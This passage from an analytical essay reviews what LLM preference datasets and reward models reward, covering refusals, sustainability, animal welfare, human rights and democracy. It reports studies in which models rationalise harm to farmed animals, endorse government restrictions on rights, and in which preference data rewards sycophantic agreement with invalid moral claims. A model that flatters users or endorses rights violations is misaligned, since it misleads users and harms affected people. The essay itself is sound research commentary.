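| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | 18% |
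| Community Alignment | Focuses on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Raises social justice, the environment or AI | −5 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Offers social and systemic critique instead of optimism | −12 | 10% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes community or social ties | −20 | 17% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 | 13% |

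The same behavior can win in one dataset and lose in another. On LMArena, refusing has the largest effect of any feature, and it makes an answer less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found that one model had correctly refused a toxic or sexual request, while the other had often written something unsafe. Voters almost always preferred the unsafe text. In HH, however, engaging with a violent or illegal request lowers an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built around safety, fulfilling a harmful request lowers it by 34 points.

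The task explains much of this. Someone who asks for a sexual story on LMArena and then votes is judging whether they got what they wanted, but in the red-teaming part of HH, the more harmful answer counted as worse. A developer who combines the two datasets trains a model on conflicting signals about refusals.

A fairly small number of such pairs can have a big effect. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena votes, and it got only 8.9% of the safety questions on the benchmark RewardBench 2 right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model, its safety accuracy rose to 46.2% and its scores for other abilities hardly changed. The Purdue classifier labeled about three times that many pairs in HH as justice and rights. However, these 1,000 pairs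 were the clearest cases, and swapping a pair removes a bad example as well as adding a good one.

PRISM concludes that annotators want a model to discuss contentious topics, but with balance. The preference for discussion is clear. An answer without real information on Israel and Palestine loses 18 points, and a substantive answer on abortion gains 11. The evidence for balance is mixed. A neutral tone helps and definitive opinions hurt, but leaving out one side's arguments makes no difference. Two features that both describe avoiding personal opinions have opposite effects, +5 and −8.

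Empathy doesn't consistently help or hurt an answer either. Emotional support gains 7 points in PRISM and encouragement gains 10 on Reddit, but a focus on emotions and empathy loses 5 in Community Alignment. In HH, affirmation and good wishes have no effect, and substantive advice beats brief enthusiasm by 6 points. This fits Anthropic's instructions, in which a friendly reply that did not begin to help was marked down.

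### Did people vote against sustainability?

Movva and colleagues think the answers that mentioned sustainability lost in Community Alignment because sustainability had nothing to do with the question. They doubt that the annotators don't care about the environment, since 75% of them place themselves in the political center or on the left.

In one example, a user asks for stylish outfits for a formal event. The chosen answer suggests a black tuxedo, while the rejected one says that sustainability should come first and recommends renting or buying second-hand. In another, a beginner wants help building a website, and the rejected answer starts with the environmental impact of web hosting. Someone who cares a great deal about the climate could easily find both rejected answers annoying.

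The remaining features show the same pattern. Answers that emphasize technology lose 19 points, those with an economic framing lose 14, and those that focus on luxury lose 10. Answers that emphasize education or the arts lose 5 or 6. These themes have little in common except that the user may not have asked about them. An answer that gives concrete suggestions and does not turn the question into an ethical or systemic critique gains 36 points. The prompt for diverse values may be the cause, since an easy way to follow it is to give every answer a theme, whether or not the theme fits.

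Irrelevance probably doesn't explain the whole effect, because annotators of different political views would then penalize sustainability about equally. Instead, the penalty varies significantly with their politics and their country. Movva and colleagues estimate that the coefficient has a mean of −0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.22 across individual annotators. If the coefficients follow a normal distribution, as their model assumes, about 10% of annotators prefer answers that emphasize sustainability. Most people seem to have marked down advice they did not want, and some minded it less, perhaps because they share the value.

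A clean test would separate requests about the environment from other requests. If sustainability won in the first group and lost in the second, the data would show a preference for relevance. Movva and colleagues do not report this split.

A reward model may not learn this distinction. If the answer that mentions sustainability loses in nearly every training pair where the topic appears, the model can fit the data by giving any mention a low score. It might then give a low score to a useful answer when someone asks how to cut their household emissions. Movva and colleagues warn developers about this kind of overgeneralization. The same could happen to concern for farm animals if it appeared mainly in answers to requests for a quick omelette recipe.

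### Values without a feature

None of the seven feature lists mentions animals, human rights, democracy, privacy or discrimination. This could be because the answers never differed on these values, so annotators had no chance to express a preference.

This is probably close to true for some values and datasets. PRISM's list, unlike Community Alignment's, has no feature for environmental concern or social justice, so the answers in PRISM seem to have differed on these themes too rarely to measure a preference.

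But an autoencoder with 32 features has to use them for differences that are common or large. The rarest feature on the HH list appears in 4% of pairs. When Movva and colleagues allowed 128 features for Community Alignment, the number of distinct, well-described ones rose from 24 to 72. They kept 32 as the default because the extra features were more often redundant and did not improve predictions. That default works well for summarizing a dataset but poorly for finding rare values. If a value has no feature, the answers may still have differed on it, but only rarely or subtly. The labels in SEAL show that this limitation matters for discrimination in HH.

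### Scoring the reward model

Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label both answers in 160,800 HH pairs for a set of features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, are what HH was meant to teach. The others, which the researchers call spoiler features, are traits that a reward model might pick up by accident, such as eloquence or a positive tone. Several of these spoiler features are about respect for others, including whether the last reply discriminates against a group, violates someone's privacy or contains an insult.

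The team then took two public reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One had trained on the WebGPT comparisons and two other datasets without a safety focus, and the other had trained on the same data plus HH. For each, the researchers fitted

$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where $r(t)$ is the score of conversation $t$ and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if its last reply has feature $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. Each pair $i$ has its own constant $\alpha_i$, which absorbs whatever its two conversations share. As in preference training itself, only differences between the two answers count. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the number of points that the feature adds to the score when all the other labelled features stay the same.

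| Feature of the last reply | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | Points before HH | Points after HH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless | 94.2% | 89.5% | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | 78.2% | 70.3% | +0.79 | +1.08 |
| Eloquent | 32.4% | 26.6% | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Refuses | 4.8% | 4.8% | −0.12 | +0.61 |
| Honest | 96.3% | 93.5% | −0.26 | −0.17 |
| Coherent | 87.3% | 79.8% | +0.23 | −0.38 |
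| Discriminates | 1.3% | 2.4% | −0.02 | −0.21 |
| Breaks privacy | 0.6% | 1.2% | +0.50 | −1.10 |
| Contains an insult | 0.4% | 1.1% | +0.11 | −0.24 |

The first two columns of figures show differences that the Purdue audit could not detect. GPT-4 Turbo judged about 2,100 chosen answers and 3,900 rejected ones discriminatory. Breaches of privacy were twice as common among rejected answers as among chosen ones, and insults were nearly three times as common. So HH does favor some rights-based values, as most people would want. The differences appear here because these labels describe the last reply, whereas the Purdue label mostly depended on the subject of the conversation.

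These labels cover only violations, however. SEAL has no label for defending a right, so its results don't show whether HH rewards that.

Training on HH changed the reward model largely as one would hope. Harmlessness went from a penalty of 0.85 points to a bonus of 2.09, and privacy breaches went from a bonus to a penalty of more than a point. If the scores work as in the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of 2.09 points corresponds to an 89% chance of winning the comparison. The penalty for discrimination is much smaller, but GPT-4 Turbo will usually have labelled a discriminatory reply harmful too, in which case the reply also misses the harmlessness bonus and loses about 2.3 points in all.

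The reward model trained on HH scores a coherent answer 0.38 points lower than an incoherent one with the same other labels, even though chosen answers are more coherent than rejected ones. Before it was trained on HH, it scored coherent answers slightly higher. Many chosen answers in the red-teaming part are non-answers, so the model may have learned to treat confused answers as safe. This explanation is speculative, because coherence overlaps with helpfulness and the regression has to split the effect between them.

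Refusals are equally common among chosen and rejected answers, but the model scores an answer higher if it is a refusal. Refusals probably win against harmful answers and lose against helpful ones, which would balance out in the totals.

The coefficients also depend on which model does the labelling. Revel and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo's labels with those of two smaller models on 1% of the data. Agreement was high for harmlessness and coherence and lower for helpfulness. For eloquence and tone, the labels were in some cases unrelated, so the coefficients for those two traits deserve little confidence.

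### When the reward model and the annotators disagree

Revel and colleagues also measured how often the reward model scored the rejected answer higher, a rate they call alignment resistance. It fell from 43% before training on HH to 26% after. In 8% of all pairs, the model scored the annotators' preferred answer higher before training but not after.

This could equally be noise in the workers' choices, although the term implies that the reward model failed. Matching 74% of those choices, on data the model was trained on, is reasonable given that Anthropic's own researchers matched only about 63%. GPT-4 Turbo's labels offer some evidence on who was right. Where they favored one answer, they agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where both reward models had also agreed with the annotators. They did so on just 34% of the pairs where both reward models had disagreed with the annotators,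 which means they matched the reward models on about two-thirds of those pairs. Either many of these human choices were careless or forced, or language models share preferences that people don't have.

In 73% of the pairs, the labels for helpfulness and harmlessness favored neither answer. Revel and colleagues take this to mean that the answers in many pairs are hard to tell apart, which matches what they found when they read the data themselves. But yes-or-no labels exaggerate the problem, because two helpful answers get the same label even when one is much better.

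Tone had its own measurable effect. The researchers used a language model to reword 1% of the pairs without changing their meaning, and the reward model's agreement with the annotators fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewording made the chosen answer less positive, the odds that the reward model would now get the pair wrong rose by 13%.

Revel and colleagues report a resistance rate of 49% for the WebGPT comparisons and 66% for a set of text summaries. These figures may really be success rates, because a reward model that preferred the wrong summary 66% of the time would do worse than guessing. On either reading, the reward model did about as well as guessing on WebGPT, so it learned almost nothing about what those contractors preferred.

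### What each method can miss

The autoencoder can find features that nobody thought to look for. A researcher would be unlikely to list "emphasizes sustainability" in advance as something annotators penalize. SEAL measures only the features on its list, but it can measure rare ones because GPT-4 Turbo checks every answer for each one. The two replies differ on discrimination in at most 3.7% of HH pairs, which may be why the autoencoder has no feature for it. The methods also differ in what they predict. Movva and colleagues predict the annotators' choices, while Revel and colleagues predict a particular reward model's scores, which also reflect that model's earlier training.

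*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a third method. A language model reads one pair of answers at a time, along with the annotator's choice, and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then merges similar principles, tests how well each one reproduces the annotators' choices, and keeps the best as a short "constitution". The paper applies this method to LMArena and PRISM data, among others, but not to HH.

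Movva and colleagues ran this method on five datasets, including HH, and compared the top ten features from each approach. In regressions that controlled for length, 43 of their own 50 features significantly predicted choices, compared with 28 of the 50 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Its principles tended to be general, such as answering the question directly and with specifics, and they did not capture the votes against refusals on LMArena or the result for sustainability. The comparison comes from the team behind the rival method, but the design of Inverse Constitutional AI gives an independent reason to expect such gaps, because by default it discards any principle relevant to less than 10% of the pairs. About 3% of the conversations in HH are mainly about justice and rights, so a principle about rights would probably be discarded even if it predicted every relevant choice correctly.

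Ranking features by overall importance also hides rare values. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to mark which answer shows a trait more. It multiplies the trait's agreement with the human choices (from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance) by the share of pairs in which the answers differ on that trait. On LMArena data, structured formatting scores +0.17, conciseness −0.09 and refusing only −0.05.

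That last figure agrees with the much larger one from Movva and colleagues, because an effect of −31 points in 16% of pairs gives −0.31 × 0.16, or about −0.05, across all pairs. A trait can decide most of the comparisons in which it appears and still rank below conciseness. If the answers in a dataset differ on human rights in 1% of pairs, the score for human rights can't exceed ±0.01, even if the annotators choose the same side every time.

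## Human rights, democracy and animal welfare in the data

The smallest category in the Purdue audit, justice and rights, covers both human rights and animal rights. It contains 203 of the 6,501 hand-labelled items, but the annotators recorded only the category, so the audit gives no separate figure for either. Obi and colleagues list eleven narrower values in this category. Animal rights is one, and most of the others, such as equality, fairness, autonomy and dignity, mainly concern people. As an illustration, if all eleven values were equally common, about 18 items would concern animal rights, or 0.3% of the sample.

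Animals also appear in other categories. Empathy covers the plight of a "human or animal", and the annotators used it for requests for advice on showing love to animals. A question about leash laws might count as Duty, which includes obeying the law. Rereading the 203 items would therefore give only a minimum count of items about animals. Obi and colleagues suggest that later work could label the narrower values separately.

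The audit's taxonomy has no category for democracy, and none of its narrower values is democracy, voting, free expression or a free press. The abstract still reports that "prosocial and democratic values" were the least represented, and gives well-being, justice, and human and animal rights as examples. Only one of the works cited for the taxonomy has "democracy" in its title, and Obi and colleagues list it under Information Seeking. If a user asked whether a president may postpone an election, an annotator could reasonably choose Duty, Justice or Wisdom/Knowledge. The counts show that rights are rarely the main subject of an item, but they don't show how often democracy is.

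### A slave, a dog and a hen

In the audit's example for animal rights, a user argues that hitting their dog is no different from hitting their PlayStation, since they own both and nobody would stop them from hitting the PlayStation. The assistant replies that hurting dogs is illegal and that there are many reasons why the user might think it wrong, but it doesn't name any, not even the obvious one that dogs, unlike PlayStations, feel pain.

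A model that imitates this exchange learns to answer a moral question about animals with a statement about the law. The reply to the would-be slave owner gives even less of an answer, since it only asks whether the user is sure.

If the dog reply were the preferred answer in a preference pair, what the pair taught would depend on the rejected answer. Preferring the reply to an explanation of how to hit a dog without leaving marks would teach a model not to assist cruelty, while preferring it to an explanation of how dogs suffer would teach the model to leave the suffering out.

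Relying on the law works tolerably well for dogs but badly for hens, because keeping hens in small cages is legal in many places. Whether a practice is illegal is a factual question, and the answer depends on the country and the species. Cruelty is a moral question, but most people agree on it, at least when someone hurts an animal for fun. Farming is harder because the harm is lawful and part of ordinary production, and people disagree about whether cheap food justifies it. Diet also involves the user's own health, religion and habits, and a user who asks for a chicken recipe did not raise or kill the chicken. A dataset could have thousands of items about beating dogs and still teach a model nothing useful about legality, farming or diet.

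### Animal abuse in safety datasets

Some safety datasets have a separate category for animals. In *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), more than 70 annotators checked question-and-answer pairs for 14 kinds of harm, including animal abuse. The definition covers physical abuse, neglect and "any behavior that causes distress or harm to an animal", as well as content that promotes such behavior. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which uses the same categories, shortens the definition to cruelty or harm inflicted on animals.

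Ji and colleagues describe animal abuse as a less prevalent theme in BeaverTails. They separately chart the minor categories, which make up less than 6% of the unsafe data. If animal abuse is one of these, as seems likely, it accounts for at most about 11,000 of the 333,963 annotated pairs (3.3%), and possibly far fewer.

The instructions to annotators suggest a narrower reading than the literal definition, which would cover most animal farming because cages and slaughter cause distress. Killing or controlling pests does not count, but an answer must not encourage people to take perverse pleasure in harming animals or to disrespect animals' bodies. Other animal subjects fall under separate categories, such as banned goods for ivory and rhinoceros horn, and property crime for stealing a neighbor's dog. Eating dog meat is classed as a controversial topic, on which a safe answer should be neutral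 and present both sides.

Suppose a farmer asks how to fit as many laying hens as possible into a barn. One answer gives the dimensions of the cages, and another adds that hens in such cages can't spread their wings. Annotators would probably mark both as safe, because caging hens is ordinary farming. They would then rank the answers separately for harmlessness and helpfulness. For harmlessness, the instructions favor objective evidence, which might raise the rank of the answer that mentions the wings, but they also favor a neutral stance, which might lower it. For helpfulness, annotators should disregard law and morality because "what is important is to get the job done". The ban on abuse therefore gives the model no clear signal about the hens.

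The questions also tend to be about cruelty rather than routine harm, because Ji and colleagues took most of them from the opening lines of red-teaming conversations. Someone trying to provoke a bad answer is more likely to ask about torturing a cat than about the stocking density of a barn.

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) expanded the scheme to 19 categories, keeping animal abuse and adding environmental damage. The dataset contains 265,000 question-and-answer pairs based on 44,600 prompts, and a language model wrote 63.6% of the prompts. The team gave the model safety guidelines and sample prompts for each category and had it generate each category's prompts separately. A team using this method can decide how many questions about animals to include. The model had been fine-tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples, whose instructions hardly touch on rights, but it could evidently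 write about subjects that were rare in that data when asked.

PKU-SafeRLHF also grades harm as minor, moderate or severe. Minor harm has short-term effects on individuals, who recover without outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks the law, and severe harm often affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. A lawful practice that affects billions of hens does not clearly fit any of these grades.

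### How models judge the use of animals

Most tests of models' attitudes to animals look for speciesism, or discrimination based on species. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 1,003 first-person statements. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the statements, and people checked them. In a typical one, the speaker loves a new jacket made of soft, durable pig leather. More than half are about meat, and others are about hunting, fur and leather.

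The models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified statements about fur as wrong most often (49%), followed by hunting (38%), leather (30%) and meat (28%). This order roughly follows Western custom. The share classified as wrong did not rise in newer models. It was 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 19% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

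The 86% is weaker evidence of understanding than it seems, because every statement in the benchmark is speciesist by design and a model that always answered "speciesist" would score 100%. The 34% is a failure only if one accepts that wearing leather and eating meat are wrong. Otherwise, it may show that the models can apply the word "speciesist" without sharing the ethical view behind it.

In a different experiment, which does not depend on that judgment, Jotautaitė and colleagues asked four models to continue phrases about killing, processing or eating an animal. When the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, the models went along with the phrase 59% of the time on average, though Gemini 1.5 Pro objected to most of these prompts. When it was a cat, dog or dolphin, they refused 95% of the time. The models rationalized violence in 19.4% of the cases about farmed animals and 0.6% of those about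 the other animals. This gap is hard to explain by how much the animals can suffer, even for someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat.

Comparisons between models and people give mixed results. On a seven-point questionnaire where higher scores mean more speciesism, US adults averaged about 3.6 and seven models scored between 1.8 and 3.3. But when the models had to choose which of two sinking boats to save, they nearly always chose one human over as many as 100 dogs or pigs, and they favored humans more strongly than adults or children did. When a human and a chimpanzee had equal mental capacities and only one could get a medicine, all seven models had no preference, while people favored the human. Models may therefore give more weight to mental capacity than to species. They may also have seen these published questionnaires during training, as Jotautaitė and colleagues assume.

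These results don't show why the models behave this way. Jotautaitė and colleagues suspect that the causes are the training text, which mostly treats farming as normal, and alignment methods that aim at human preferences. The refusals about dogs could come from fine-tuning on a category like animal abuse, or from pretraining on text by people who care about dogs but eat pigs. To separate these two explanations, researchers would have to run the same prompts on a model before and after fine-tuning, and then vary the number of examples about animals.

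AnimalHarmBench, which Kanepajs and colleagues presented in 2025, measures the risk that a model's answers will lead to animals being harmed. It uses questions from Reddit as well as synthetic ones, so it comes closer to ordinary use than a survey does. Sentient Futures has since updated the benchmark and presents the new version as a test of how models reason about animal welfare. Faunalytics' *CompassionBench* starts from the problem that nearly any model will say it cares about animals, because that is the expected answer, but may not reflect this in its practical advice. Both groups work on behalf of animals, so it would be useful for others to repeat their tests. Like the speciesism tests, these benchmarks measure finished models, so they can't by themselves trace an answer to fine-tuning data.

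### When a government restricts rights

Tests of human rights have a firmer reference point in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, wrote scenarios in which a government restricts one of 24 rights in the Declaration. The restriction was either minor or severe, and came in normal times, during civil unrest or after a natural disaster. This made 144 scenarios, or 1,152 once translated into a total of eight languages. Eleven models wrote a paragraph in response to each, and GPT-4.1 graded the answers from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

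All eleven models endorsed limits on economic, social and cultural rights, such as education and social security, more readily than limits on political and civil rights. They also endorsed restrictions more after a natural disaster than during unrest. Most models endorsed restrictions more in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5's endorsement varied the most by language, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.6 in Hindi.

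Endorsing a restriction is sometimes reasonable. Most people would support closing roads in a flood, even though it limits freedom of movement. Samway and colleagues had four people judge 20 of the scenarios, a very small human sample, and nine of the eleven models differed significantly from them, mostly by endorsing restrictions more. The grades are also approximate, because two human raters gave the same grade to only 56% of 100 answers, though they were within one point on 95%.

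Instructions changed the results far more than most other factors. The researchers told each model to staunchly defend either individual rights or government authority, which changed the average score in English by 3.10 points out of a possible 4. When told to defend government authority, Gemma 3 27B endorsed nearly every restriction, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged only 2.4. Both received the same instruction, so the difference must come from how their developers built and trained them, but the experiment doesn't show which stage of training caused it. Samway and colleagues leave open whether the overall patterns come from training data, alignment or something else.

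*UDHRBench* (2026) covers all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 1,124 questions. Experts judged 4,496 answers from ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and Fanar, and their agreement was good (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement). They found that answers that violated rights appealed to efficiency, risk management or scientific neutrality more often than they openly rejected the rights, which was rare.

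The benchmark doesn't trace the violations to any dataset, but they still matter for the design of fine-tuning data. A memo that recommends detaining asylum seekers because it speeds up processing may contain no insult, threat or slur, so an annotator looking for offensive language would let it pass. To teach a model to notice the problem, a dataset would need pairs in which both answers are polite and competent but only one takes the right to liberty into account. The audit's example about buying a slave is too blatant to teach this.

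Labelling such cases is possible but difficult. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025), a language model checked answers against each article of the Declaration and matched human labels on 91% of a sample of 150. Most of its errors were on complex cases where interpretation depended on context and human annotators also differed with each other.

### Demonstrations, elections and the press

Article 20 of the Declaration protects freedom of assembly, but BeaverTails' instructions for the category of violence and incitement list "encouraging users to participate in demonstrations" alongside arson and street shootings. An annotator who followed them would mark an answer unsafe if it encouraged someone to join a peaceful march against a rent increase. Since safe answers must always rank above unsafe ones, the resulting pair would teach a model to prefer a reply that did not encourage the march. It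 is unclear how many such pairs exist, and many of the questions may concern riots because they came from red-teaming. Still, adding safety data can apparently either support or undermine a democratic freedom.

Neither BeaverTails nor PKU-SafeRLHF has a category for rigging an election or silencing a newspaper. PKU-SafeRLHF does have categories for endangering national security and disrupting public order, grounds that governments often use to restrict protest. Annotators could file election fraud under a broader heading, such as white-collar crime or misinformation, but the category names don't suggest it.

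Researchers have begun to test models on democracy directly. A 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues, which Samway and colleagues cite, looked for democratic and authoritarian leanings, and *AuAu* (2026) is a benchmark for auditing authoritarian alignment. *The Democratic Paradox in Large Language Models' Underestimation of Press Freedom* (2025) instead concerns a factual error, since a model can rate a country's press as less free than it is while strongly approving of a free press. Better information about the countries might correct this error, but more examples that praise democracy would not.

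Refusals and hedging can also affect groups unequally. A 2025 study by Javed and colleagues, described by Samway and colleagues, found that models hedge or fail to affirm rights at different rates depending on whose rights the question is about. This observed difference could come from pretraining or from data like the red-teaming part of HH, where mentions of some groups are concentrated.

### Should developers add these values deliberately?

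Sentient Futures argues that blind spots about animal welfare are especially unlikely to be corrected through other kinds of feedback. Animals can't complain about a bad answer or rate it poorly, as users can. Paid annotators could do so on their behalf, but only if they care enough about animals and their instructions allow it.

A small example shows how much they would have to care. Suppose an annotator scores an answer by its value to the user plus $w$ times its value to the hens. Answer A is 0.3 points better for the user because it is shorter, and answer B is 2 points better for the hens. B gets the higher score only if

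$$2w > 0.3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad w > 0.15$$

If most annotators give the hens a weight of 0.05, hiring more annotators from the same pool won't change the outcome. A developer who thinks the hens deserve more weight has to say so in the instructions or choose different annotators.

A model's answer can also affect people outside the conversation. Samway and colleagues report that the UK Home Office has piloted language models to summarize country-of-origin information for asylum cases, and that a court in Shenzhen uses one to help judges draft opinions. The applicant or defendant never sees the model's answer, and the official who does may care most about speed. The argument for deliberately including rights is strong in such settings because the official already has a legal duty to respect many of them.

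Jotautaitė and colleagues argue that because models are widely used for education and advice, they can reinforce current attitudes toward animals or challenge them. In their view, if society undervalues farmed animals, a model that repeats society's attitudes helps entrench them. They think the problem is tractable because models already recognize speciesist statements and would only need to judge them differently.

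Critics object to the last step. Thoughtful people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong, and a developer that trained a model to condemn it would press one answer on a very large number of users. BeaverTails instead asks for neutral answers on controversial topics. Unrequested advice can also be unhelpful, which may be why answers that brought up sustainability lost so often in Community Alignment. Models follow instructions readily, so a vegan user can ask for advice that takes animals into account.

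But neutrality has problems too. Someone must decide which questions are controversial, and that decision reflects a place and time. The BeaverTails instructions name dog meat as controversial but don't mention pork, although both raise much the same question about the animal. A model that refuses to discuss cooking a dog but explains how to cook a pig isn't neutral. The option to ask for different advice also helps only the people who write the prompts, and the asylum applicant can't add an instruction to the official's software.

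The critics have a strong case against unrequested moral advice, but it doesn't justify leaving these subjects out of the data. A model can't give a balanced answer about battery cages if it has never learned how to discuss them. A model trained on the subject also doesn't have to raise it everywhere. The chosen answer could be just the recipe when a user asks for a quick omelette, and an accurate description of how the hens live when a shopper asks what "free-range" means.

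The farmer who wants to fit more hens into a barn is a harder case, because the animals' welfare is directly at stake but the farmer did not ask about it. Answering the question fully and briefly mentioning the effects on the hens seems to me a defensible default, though others would choose a different one.

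## Newer preference sets and those built around values

The datasets that Obi and colleagues audited date from 2021 to 2023, and developers can now choose from newer public preference datasets. In most of these, judges still assess accuracy and usefulness. Three others, PRISM, Community Alignment and CoVal, were designed to record what people value.

### What developers use now

The leading AI companies don't publish the preference data behind their current models, so outsiders can't audit it as the Purdue team audited HH. Most developers of open-weight models don't publish theirs either. One exception is the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which published the preference data for its 2024 Tulu 3 models.

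The older HH set is still standard in research. Movva and colleagues describe mixing several preference datasets as common practice, so a model can be trained on old pairs alongside newer ones. But developers disclose so little that nobody can say how many current models have trained on HH or the WebGPT comparisons.

Four newer sources of general-purpose preference data are especially well known. UltraFeedback, from 2023, contains answers from several language models and GPT-4's preferences among them (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*). The Tulu 3 mixture uses a similar method, with a later OpenAI model as the judge. NVIDIA's HelpSteer series relies on paid annotators, and LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) collects its visitors' votes.

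| Dataset | Source of prompts | Judge | What the judge considers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UltraFeedback | Existing collections of instructions and questions | GPT-4 | Following instructions, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| Tulu 3 mixture | Existing collections plus newly generated prompts | Mainly GPT-4o | The same four |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly conversations that ChatGPT users had shared | Paid annotators | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
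| LMArena | Visitors' own prompts | The same visitors | Whichever answer they prefer |

None of these criteria mentions empathy, fairness or rights. A judge may still reward them under "helpfulness", but the instructions encourage this no more than OpenAI's instructions to the WebGPT contractors did.

Published breakdowns of these sets usually group prompts by task. HelpSteer3, for example, separates general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts. This is useful to someone training a coding assistant, but it doesn't show which values the prompts involve. A request for help wording a letter about a wheelchair ramp and a request for a limerick would both count as general.

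### Claims about facts and claims about morals

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a count of values, and it covers an audited dataset and two newer ones. It studies sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user when the situation calls for correction or resistance. To find out whether human feedback rewards sycophancy, the team sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. A language model then picked out the examples in which the user makes a claim and sorted the claims by content.

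| Share of examples with a claim about | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | 91.7% | 86.4% | 59.4% |
| Morals or relationships | 12.6% | 18.1% | 30.2% |
| The user's own actions or work | 47.9% | 63.9% | 69.4% |
| The user's view of themselves | 13.3% | 9.8% | 37.0% |
| The nature of AI | 6.2% | 8.9% | 2.8% |
| *Number of examples* | *18,064* | *12,759* | *10,964* |

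Factual claims dominate HH, which fits the Purdue result, and Chatbot Arena is similar. The share of examples with moral and interpersonal claims is more than twice as high in Community Alignment as in HH. An example can have several labels, and those in Community Alignment have slightly more on average (2.0, against 1.7 in HH), but this explains little of the difference, because moral and interpersonal claims also make up 15% of all labels in Community Alignment and only 7% in HH.

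These figures aren't directly comparable with the Purdue ones. The filter drops a lot of ordinary information-seeking, because a user who only asks for the nearest flu clinic makes no claim. The moral category is also much wider than justice and rights, since it includes a grievance against a sister-in-law as well as a defence of torture. The 12.6% for HH is therefore compatible with the 3.12% that the Purdue annotators put under justice and rights. The share of Community Alignment's 30.2% that concerns rights is unknown.

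The datasets also differ in how much their judges reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded answers on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, then compared the preferred answer in each pair with the rejected one.

| | HH | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred answer agrees more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agree equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
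| Preferred answer agrees less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| More agreeable answer's share of the untied pairs | 59% | 59% | 52% |

Two other language models, used as graders on part of the data, also found that preferred answers agree more with the user on average in all three sets. For moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid, the gap between the first and third rows widens to 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH and −2.3 in Community Alignment. For example, if a user defends cheating on a partner, Arena's voters tend to prefer the answer that agrees. More moral content in a dataset would do harm if voters favored agreement with invalid claims in this way.

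Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that part of the contrast comes from how each project collected its choices. An Arena voter is free to pick whichever model's answer they like, while a Community Alignment annotator knows that the task is about values. This is plausible, but the prompts and candidate answers also differ, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

### PRISM: asking people to bring up their values

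The simplest way to get more value-laden prompts is to ask for them. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, through the research platform Prolific. They asked each person for six conversations with language models, two of each kind:

- unguided, about anything at all
- values-guided, about something important to the participant, such as work, religion, family or politics
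- controversy-guided, about something on which people in their community or country would disagree

Up to four models answered the opening message. The participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which the participant did not see. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

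The guidance worked: the type of conversation significantly affected which topics people raised. If people kept to their quotas, about two-thirds of the conversations should be about values or controversies, which is a higher share than would arise in everyday use. Kirk and colleagues kept the unguided third as a baseline.

Before talking to any model, participants also filled in a survey about how important various qualities are in a language model. They gave factuality, fluency and helpfulness average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100, with little disagreement. Reflecting their own values averaged 54, with opinions spread over most of the scale. When they wrote their own instructions for an AI, the recurring principles were factuality, professionalism, humanness and harmlessness. These answers complicate the case against information-utility values, because a dataset that mostly rewards accurate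 and useful answers matches what most of these people say they want. However, the survey asked about AI in general, and someone who mainly wants facts may still care a great deal about how a model handles a specific issue, such as their asylum claim.

Unlike HH, PRISM links each rating to the person who made it. A developer can check whether Muslims and Christians rated answers about religion differently, or weight the ratings so that one group doesn't outweigh another. But people can only rate the answers they see, a limitation that PRISM's careful recruitment could not solve.

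### Why four answers can amount to one

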